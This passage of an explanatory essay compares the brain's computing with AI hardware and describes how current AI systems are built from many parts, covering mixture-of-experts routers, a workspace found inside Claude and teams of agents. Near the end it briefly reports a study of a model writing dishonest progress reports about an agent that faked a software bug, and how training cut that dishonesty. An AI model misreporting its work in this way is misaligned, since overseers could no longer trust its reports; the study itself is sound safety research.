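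There is good reason to think that no fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 exists. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so such a method could be used to solve quickly in parallel every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, although nobody has proved it.

The other examples are closer to everyday problems. Idealised billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another can also imitate any computer, so if Rule 110 is inherently serial, predicting exactly where many colliding objects will end up is too. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for certain decision problems in which each choice changes the situation for the next. They also think school mathematics is probably serial, because solving a typical problem involves calculating some quantities and then using them to calculate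 others.

Some experiments fit the hypothesis that certain problems are inherently serial. On several sets of mathematics problems, a model that wrote one long chain of thought did better than one that spent the same number of words on many short attempts and took a majority vote. In a task with a simulated humanoid robot, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly 100 times as many weights. These results show that depth is valuable, but they are weaker evidence that the problems are inherently serial. A majority vote is a crude way to use parallel effort, since no attempt can build on what another has found. Deeper networks may also have been easier to train on the robot task.

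Extra steps do not always add depth. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these rounds do not let the model solve inherently serial problems. This fits the finding that one such model's image quality stopped improving after about 300 rounds.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the hypothesis. A problem that is serial in its hardest cases may still have a parallel solution in most of the cases people meet, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, nobody can follow every molecule in a cooling cup of coffee, but a simple formula predicts the coffee's temperature well. Their illustration, a hard Sudoku puzzle in which every blank depends on others, is less strictly serial than they suggest, because different processors could each try a different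 number in the same blank. On harder puzzles, however, the number of combinations would soon exceed any supply of processors.

Where the hypothesis holds, it applies to brains as much as to chips. To find row 1,000 of Rule 110 from a single 1, someone would need to fill in about 500,000 cells. This would take nearly six days at one cell a second, while a core that updated ten billion cells a second would take 50 microseconds. Current language models have a much smaller advantage in serial speed. Based on the A100's figures, multiplying two tables takes a tenth of a millisecond, while a fast neuron takes five milliseconds between spikes, so each step is about 50 times faster. Using more chips would not shorten that step much, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend investing in processors with higher clock rates and less delay in moving data.

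## How much computing a brain does, and how machines compare

Estimates of the brain's computing range from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, and the 10<sup>15</sup> used above to compare a brain with a single core is only one of them. At the low end, one modern AI chip could do the work of a hundred brains, while at the high end all the computers in the world could not do the work of one. Most of these estimates are in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. They describe how much of this arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's jobs, since neurons do not do arithmetic in this form.

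### Methods of estimating

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which researchers understand well and whose abilities are similar to those robots need. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.

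Multiplying by size is the weak step. Moravec's figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give a factor of only 1,000, which would lower the estimate to 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second. The method also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. Moravec acknowledged that 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron is probably too few to simulate a real one, but the estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

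*When will computer hardware* checks the result against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate for the brain.

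A second method counts the spikes that reach synapses. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> a second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives Carlsmith's range. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed.

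Estimates of the brain's computing speed depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, Bostrom estimated from the number of synapses that the brain performs at most 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. His calculation assumed about 100 spikes a second. With the few spikes a second that Zheng and Meister give for the cortex, the same calculation gives less than 10<sup>16</sup>.

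The highest estimates are for simulating a brain in detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a network of simple spiking neurons would take 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into many compartments and tracking the electrical state of each would take 10<sup>22</sup>, and adding the cell's chemistry would raise this to 10<sup>25</sup>. Most of this difference comes from the level of detail rather than disagreement about the brain.

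Physics gives a reason to think that the last figure, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, far exceeds the computing a brain does. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) puts this minimum at 2.97 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s is about 1,500 times more than a brain can do. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight, partly because a computation can in principle avoid erasing information. Simulating a system can also take more computing than the system itself does. For example, tracking every electron in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer, although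 the calculator only adds up a few numbers.

### The complexity of a single neuron

Allowing 100 FLOP per synaptic event may be too little if neurons do more than add up their inputs. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals from other cells. A dendrite can produce its own spikes, which amplify signals on nearby branches but do not always make the whole cell fire. A neuron with many such branches may work more like a small network than like one unit in a language model.

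Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of a neuron by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a large cell from the cortex. Given varied patterns of input, the network had to predict the cell's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. It needed seven layers, and the version published in 2021 gave a range of five to eight. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 of the simple units used in artificial networks. Human neurons may be even harder to imitate, because in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of the same size matched models of human cells less accurately than models of rat cells.

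The number of layers needed depends on what the network has to predict and how accurately. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which two layers were enough to predict a neuron's average firing rate, rather than the timing of each spike. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that even on the harder task of predicting spike timing, the seven-layer design does almost as well with four layers.

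The estimate also depends on the kind of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) argued that the earlier design was poorly suited because it had no internal memory and had to recompute everything from a long record of past inputs. Their network has memory units whose contents fade over time, as the voltage of a real neuron does. It matched the same model neuron with far fewer adjustable weights. The last column below gives the rough amount of computing needed for the whole cortex, assuming 16 billion neurons and a network that uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond.

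| Network imitating one neuron | Weights | FLOP/s for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 10 million | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Standard network with memory | 266,000 | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Spieler and colleagues, basic version | 53,000 | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Spieler and colleagues, version with branches | 8,000 | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The estimate fell more than a thousandfold although the neuron stayed the same, so much of the apparent complexity came from the tool used to measure it. Even the smallest of these networks is still well above Carlsmith's central figure, and Spieler and colleagues regard cortical neurons as remarkably sophisticated. They found that the network needed 10 to 20 memory units and did much worse when they simplified how it combined its inputs. But the brain may not use all of this sophistication, and ELSC leaves that question to future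 work. A machine also needs to match only the results of thinking, which may not depend on the timing of every spike to the millisecond.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister found that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second, which suggests that the brain might achieve rather little with all its computing. They found similarly low rates across many tasks. The world record for memorising binary digits is equivalent to about 5 bits a second, and a player of the fast computer game StarCraft reaches about 10. The highest rates in their survey, for recognising objects, are 30 to 50. *Vision* (2025) gives about 40 bits a second for what people can recognise. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits a second, the same rate as the whole person's behaviour.

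One objection is that the figure leaves out what the body does without conscious thought. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in high figures, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change ten times a second.

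This calculation treats every posture as equally likely. In walking, each posture is largely predictable from the one before, just as letters are in English, so the true rate must be much lower. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the ten bits count only differences that change the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder does not change the text, so it adds no bits. Sauerbrei may still be right that walking over rough ground takes more than ten bits a second, since each small correction can decide whether the walker falls. Even 465 bits a second would be tiny compared with the billion or so that the senses take in.

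A more serious problem with using this figure to show that the brain computes little is that a short answer can take a lot of computing. A chess player who has 32 legal moves conveys five bits by choosing one. If Deep Blue spent three minutes on such a move, it did the equivalent of about 540 trillion instructions to produce those five bits. Zheng and Meister ask why the brain needs so many neurons, and they think noisy or redundant neurons cannot explain the number. They do not claim that the brain does little computing.

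Zheng and Meister's argument does support a low estimate of how much a person learns. Someone who took in information as fast as a champion at memorising cards, without sleeping, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The whole human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They also considered whether the brain might learn much more unconsciously. Kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes developed a changed visual cortex, but the change amounts to learning that lines fall within 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits. This example may not cover everything that people learn unconsciously, such as how to balance, but Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation of how the brain could take in far more information.

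The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the speed limit on conscious thought. If so, a machine without that limit has an advantage that people can't overcome by connecting their brains to computers. Tournament organisers already have to slow down programs that play StarCraft against people. Zheng and Meister conclude that machines will excel at every task people now perform, simply because computing power keeps doubling. Faster hardware doesn't justify that prediction, because a fast computer also needs a suitable program.

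### One data centre measured in brains

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, identified xAI's Colossus as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, and drew about 300 megawatts. Dividing those totals by an estimate for one brain gives the following results.

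| FLOP/s for one brain | Brains matched by Colossus | Power for each | Compared with 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 200,000 | 1.5 kilowatts | 75 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 2,000 | 150 kilowatts | 7,500 times |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1/50,000 | 15 terawatts | 750 billion times |

On the 10<sup>15</sup> estimate, matching one brain's computing takes about $35,000 worth of the $7 billion hardware. It uses about as much power as an electric heater, which costs 15 cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. On the 10<sup>25</sup> estimate, matching one brain would take more than four times the electricity that the world generates. Anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on the brain's detailed chemistry therefore has good reason to consider matching it out of reach for now. On the other two estimates, computing power is no obstacle to matching or exceeding the brain.

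These are maximum speeds that real programs rarely reach, so in practice the machines would match fewer brains. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while computing per watt rose 34% a year. If those trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will do 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s on 9 gigawatts. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, that is 450 watts for each brain's worth of computing, still more than 20 times what a brain uses.

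### Memory traffic

Counting FLOP/s leaves out storing numbers and moving them to the processor. Carlsmith warns that memory is often the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. He cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths and so had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Suppose a brain has 100 trillion synapses, each passing on one spike a second, and that storing each synapse's strength takes one byte, as Moravec assumed. One multiplication and one addition per spike come to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, a fifth of what one Colossus chip can do. But the most common of those chips, Nvidia's H100, has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the strengths takes 1,250 chips. Colossus can therefore do the arithmetic for 200,000 or more such brains but has enough memory for only 160.

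Reading the synapse strengths from memory can be a bigger problem than storing them. If the program reads every strength once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, it moves 10<sup>17</sup> bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second, so the program needs some 30,000 chips to read the strengths but only 200 to do the arithmetic. Reading a strength only when a spike arrives avoids most of this traffic. However, the strengths needed at any moment are scattered across memory, and chips fetch data in blocks, so most of the data fetched would go unused. A brain doesn't have to move the strengths because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it.

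A machine that stored only what a person has learned or inherited could be much smaller. Zheng and Meister put the total at about 5 gigabytes, and a single chip can hold 16 times that much. But nobody knows how to extract that information from a brain, and a program that stored it so compactly might need much more computing to use it.

### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Some people argue from the brain's low power consumption that machines cannot become much more efficient than the brain. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, made the most detailed case in 2022. He accepted that the brain uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. But a computer also needs energy to erase bits reliably and to move them around, and Cannell calculated that when this energy is included, the brain is close to the best efficiency any conventional computer could reach.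 If he is right, an AI cannot redesign its hardware to do thousands of times more computing per watt than a brain does.

Cannell's critics mostly disputed his claims about the energy needed to move bits. He treated a wire as a chain of tiny steps that must each use energy, so the total grows with every nanometre. The critics replied that a signal in a good cable or an optical fibre is not rebuilt at each step and can travel a long way on much less energy. They concluded that the brain's wiring reflects what cells can make, not a limit that applies to every computer.

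Measurements show that the brain uses far more energy than the absolute minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowflies in which processing one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, some 17 million times the minimum at human body temperature. This does not refute Cannell, who was concerned with a higher, practical limit, but it leaves much room for disagreement about where that limit is. The critics seem to have the better argument about wires, because engineers already build optical links that avoid the energy use he described. It is less certain that anyone could build a whole computer that efficient.

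The dispute is more about how much machine intelligence costs than about how intelligent a machine can be, because a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain.

### Forecasts based on the brain

If computing power were the main thing machines lacked, they should have matched people at about the time they reached the brain's level. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. An earlier estimate had put the brain at only ten trillion operations a second, and according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. In 2020, Carlsmith noted that the V100, a graphics chip, did about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000. The chip reached that speed only on the kind of arithmetic it was designed for, but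 the forecast was still very accurate for one made more than 20 years ahead.

A V100 alone did not provide human abilities, and Moravec had not expected such abilities to arrive as soon as the hardware did. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots capable of 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

A fairer test compares the computing used in learning. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, so a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 20 times the brain's total. Colossus could do 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 80 minutes at full speed. If the brain does 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s,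 its total rises to 10<sup>26</sup>. At the growth rate Pilz and colleagues report, four- to fivefold a year, training runs would have reached that about a year after GPT-4.

GPT-4, trained with about as much computing as a brain does in childhood, could write and answer questions on more subjects than any one person, but it failed at some tasks that most adults find easy. One reason it did not match people at everything is that evolution has already shaped the brain a child learns with. Networks also need more examples than people do, and therefore more computing.

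Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, allowed for this in a 2020 forecast of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She considered several amounts of training computation that might be enough. The lowest was a human lifetime's computing, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which she gave a weight of 5%. The highest was her estimate of all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The combined forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she changed her own median date to about 2040. Training runs have passed the lowest figure without producing transformative AI, as she had thought likely, but nobody can yet check the median date. The range of 17 powers of ten shows that the brain's computing power is little help in predicting the date without knowing how efficiently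 a machine will learn.

Cotra's forecast assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, for language models, the computing needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls about 500-fold in six years, compared with four- to eightfold at the rate Cotra assumed. Their estimate is based on how well models predict text, which is narrower than general ability, but it suggests that methods improved much faster than Cotra had assumed.

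Hardware and design can partly replace each other. Moravec observed in an essay published by Edge that a program which imitates the brain more abstractly might need much less computing but would be harder to devise. Training does the reverse, using a great deal of computing to find a program that nobody knows how to write. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify an image but took about 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as much, to train. The extra computing was used to find a good set of weights without anyone having to understand how people recognise a picture.

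## Current AI systems as collections of many parts

Because training finds the weights, it can also give a network an internal organisation that nobody planned. Leading AI systems now have many parts, although in the popular argument only brains are made of many small programs with a way of selecting among them. Some of these parts are inside the network, some appear as different voices in the text a model writes while it reasons, and some are whole models that share a task. How closely these systems resemble a brain depends on what the parts do and how the system selects among them.

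### Experts and routers

An ordinary language model uses all its weights to produce each word piece, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its weights. In most layers, the developers replace one large block of weights with many smaller blocks, called experts, and add a router that picks a few experts for each word piece.

The details vary, but a common version works as follows. The word piece reaches the layer as a list of numbers. The router has its own list of weights for each expert. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives that expert's score. It keeps the few highest scores and turns them into shares that add up to one. If *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of a chosen expert, its share is

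e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. These experts then process the word piece, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share.

Suppose the word piece is represented by the list (1, 2) and the router picks two of four experts. These numbers are invented, and real lists have thousands of entries.

| Expert | Router's weights | Score | Share | Expert's output |
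|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.73 | (3, −1) |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | none | does not run |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.27 | (−1, 1) |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | none | does not run |

The first number of the combined output is 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.92, and the second is −0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 1 = −0.46. The layer adds these to the original (1, 2) and passes (2.92, 1.54) to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

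The router learns which expert to use for each word piece during the same training that adjusts the experts, so an expert that helped with one word piece tends to get a higher score for similar ones. Without a correction, the router often sends most of the work to a few experts, so developers add one that spreads the work more evenly.

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them, or 3%, for each word piece. Each of its mixture layers has 384 experts, of which the router picks eight, plus one that always runs. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), by Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind, had already described a design with far more experts, each as small as a single unit, arranged in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. An expert's score is its row's score plus its column's score. The best experts must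 lie where high-scoring rows and columns cross, so the router can find them with 2,048 scores instead of more than a million. In the paper's tests, the design predicted text better than ordinary layers that used the same amount of computing. This suggests that a machine with a million small programs is feasible, but most large open models released since then still have only hundreds of experts in a layer.

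An expert also doesn't closely resemble a small program that does one kind of mental job. The developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, found that its router sent biology and philosophy papers to much the same experts. The routing depended more on grammar and the form of words than on subject. Later models with smaller experts may divide the work more by subject, but their designers don't assign one expert to faces and another to arithmetic.

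The router also chooses before any expert has run, whereas in Selfridge's Pandemonium every demon examines the image before the loudest wins. Running only the chosen experts saves a great deal of computing, but it differs from the filtering in the popular argument, which picks among processes that are already active.

### A workspace that nobody designed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a closer match inside Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for something like the global workspace that may share selected information across the brain. People can usually put such information into words, so they searched for patterns of activity that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

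Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the middle of the network affects what the model says now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer, from which the model calculates the probability of each next word. Suppose raising one number in a middle layer by 0.1 raises the final score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effects are 3 and 1 per unit, so the average is 2. The researchers averaged over a thousand texts because a pattern might lead to "spider" in a single text by accident. They called the combinations of a few such word patterns J-space.

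In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. When a third model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

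According to workspace theory, many processes should be able to use the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all at once. Over a wider range of subjects, though, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps of countries worked most reliably and swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in patterns that the lens does not capture.

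The J-space also seems to be unnecessary for routine work. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered "franc" instead of "peseta", but when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions after the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point were removed. On questions that needed several silent steps, the heaviest removal cut its accuracy to nearly zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

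The lens finds patterns by their effect on words, so it would be unsurprising if they affected what the model reports. The researchers therefore split the model's pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. This is good evidence that a small part of the network's activity has a special role.

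Content also seems to enter the J-space by a process like selection. The researchers fed the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it matched one country or the other, switching sharply when the proportions crossed a threshold. The J-space's capacity is also limited. About 25 word patterns are active at once, but many express the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

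Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They have an interest in their theory's success, and Anthropic was studying its own models, so replication by others would be valuable. Their commentary also led to harder tests. In one, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different country. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers barely affected its ability to name France, but when it was supposed to name a different country, it said France about five times as often. People similarly need deliberate control to hold back an obvious answer.

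Dehaene and Naccache also list differences. They expect the brain's workspace to have its own neurons with long axons, while the J-space shares its units with everything else the model does. Brain activity circulates in loops and continues without any input, while a transformer can loop back only by writing another word. Gurnee and colleagues add that a language model has no clearly separate processors for the workspace to connect. The lens is also incomplete, because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word piece.

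### Voices in the chain of thought

Evans and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) as evidence for debates inside a single model. Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, and to ordinary models built from the same base networks. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four kinds of behaviour typical of conversation in the models' working.

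DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text was 35 percentage points more likely than text from its non-reasoning counterpart to include a question followed by an answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift to another point of view. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. These comparisons control for the greater length of the reasoning models' texts. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also contained more internal disagreement on harder problems. When it had to reword a sentence, its reasoning included proposed changes in one voice and objections in another that these added ideas missing from the original.

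To test whether such behaviour helps, the researchers altered the activity of a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 as it played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening a pattern associated with exclamations of surprise such as "Oh!" raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

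This is strong evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped only about four points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results more often, which a careful person working alone would do too. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only part of the gain, but this again depends on a language model's counts.

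In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on Countdown problems. It earned 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, and nothing for conversation. Over 250 rounds, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model's written reasoning contained more questions, answers and disagreements. Reconciliation between views hardly increased, so the voices mostly competed.

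Copies of the model that first studied examples written as dialogues learned faster than copies that studied solutions in a single voice. After 40 rounds, the dialogue copies solved about 38% of the problems and the single-voice copies 28%. But a copy that had studied neither eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues. In a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap between dialogue and single-voice copies was larger and lasted longer, with scores of 40% and 18% after 150 rounds. Studying dialogues therefore seems to help models learn this kind of search, though the evidence comes from small models and mostly from one puzzle.

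Relying on Gemini as a judge is a moderate weakness. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, with agreement scores from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflicts, where 1 is perfect. It could also estimate how many people had spoken in transcripts of real debates with the names removed, and when there were two speakers, it assigned 82% of the words correctly. However, those debates had several real speakers, and a judge that is good at separating real people might also divide one person's changing thoughts among several imaginary ones.

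Even a perfect judge of the text could not tell whether separate processes inside the model produce the voices. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, so researchers could check whether the active experts change when the voice does. They could also test whether disrupting one voice's activity leaves the others intact. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

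### Teams of agents

Developers can also create truly separate processes by running several models at once. An AI agent, unlike one of Minsky's agents, is a whole language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Both had the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so a team could not do better simply by doing more work.

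Agents in an independent team worked alone, and the system joined their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent gave out the work and checked it. Agents in a decentralised team debated as equals. A hybrid team had a leader but also let members talk to one another. The last two columns show how the team's average score compared with a single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

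| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
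| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Across all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but some gains and losses were very large. Teams did better at financial analysis because the work divides naturally into separate jobs. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies the firm's operations, and a leader then combines their findings. A single agent with the same number of steps had to do these jobs in turn and covered each less thoroughly.

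Extra agents, like extra processors, cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Making an object in Minecraft, for example, may only require looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the list of materials, although any agent could see both at once. The agents spent effort on messages that a single agent would have spent on the task. Agents also have to summarise what they know for each other, and a summary may leave out a detail another agent needs.

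Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task's problems. That threshold is rough, because the best team still outperformed a single agent that scored 63% on office tasks. The researchers' formula explained little more than a third of the variation in results not used to fit it, although it identified the best arrangement in 87% of cases. Two of the tasks used only 20 problems each, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The exact figures will change with newer models, but teams' advantage on easily divided work should last longer because it comes from the task.

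Fixing the total number of steps makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out cases where people use teams to save time. A company that needs an answer quickly may be willing to pay for ten times as much work. The poor results of independent teams are also weak evidence about teams whose members compare or vote on their answers, since the independent teams did neither.

### Limits of the analogy

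Current AI systems resemble a brain least in how their parts come to work together. Training adjusts a network's experts and routers together in response to the same errors, so an expert learns to fit the others and may be useless in another network, unlike the nearly independent parts that Selfridge wanted. Agents in a team, by contrast, may have had little practice at dividing work with one another, because developers usually train a model first and then assign it a role through written instructions. Areas of a brain develop together, but the effects of injuries show that they also keep some independence.

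The parts of an AI system may be less varied than they look. A model uses the same weights to generate every perspective in a chain of thought, and the agents in a team are often copies of one model with different instructions. These copies can search in different places, but they start with the same knowledge and gaps.

Brains also keep learning as they work, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed during use. If a router sends a piece of text to unhelpful experts today, it will send the same text to the same experts tomorrow unless someone retrains it.

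These differences make it unsafe to infer how well a machine can think from how well a brain does. The popular argument still has a problem, though, because a form of selection among active contents appeared in Claude without anyone copying it from a brain. Engineers can also alter that selection in ways that nobody can yet match in a person. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on progress reports about work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the ethical concepts that the training had added to the J-space, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on which concepts were active while the model wrote.

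## Whether engineered minds would make human errors

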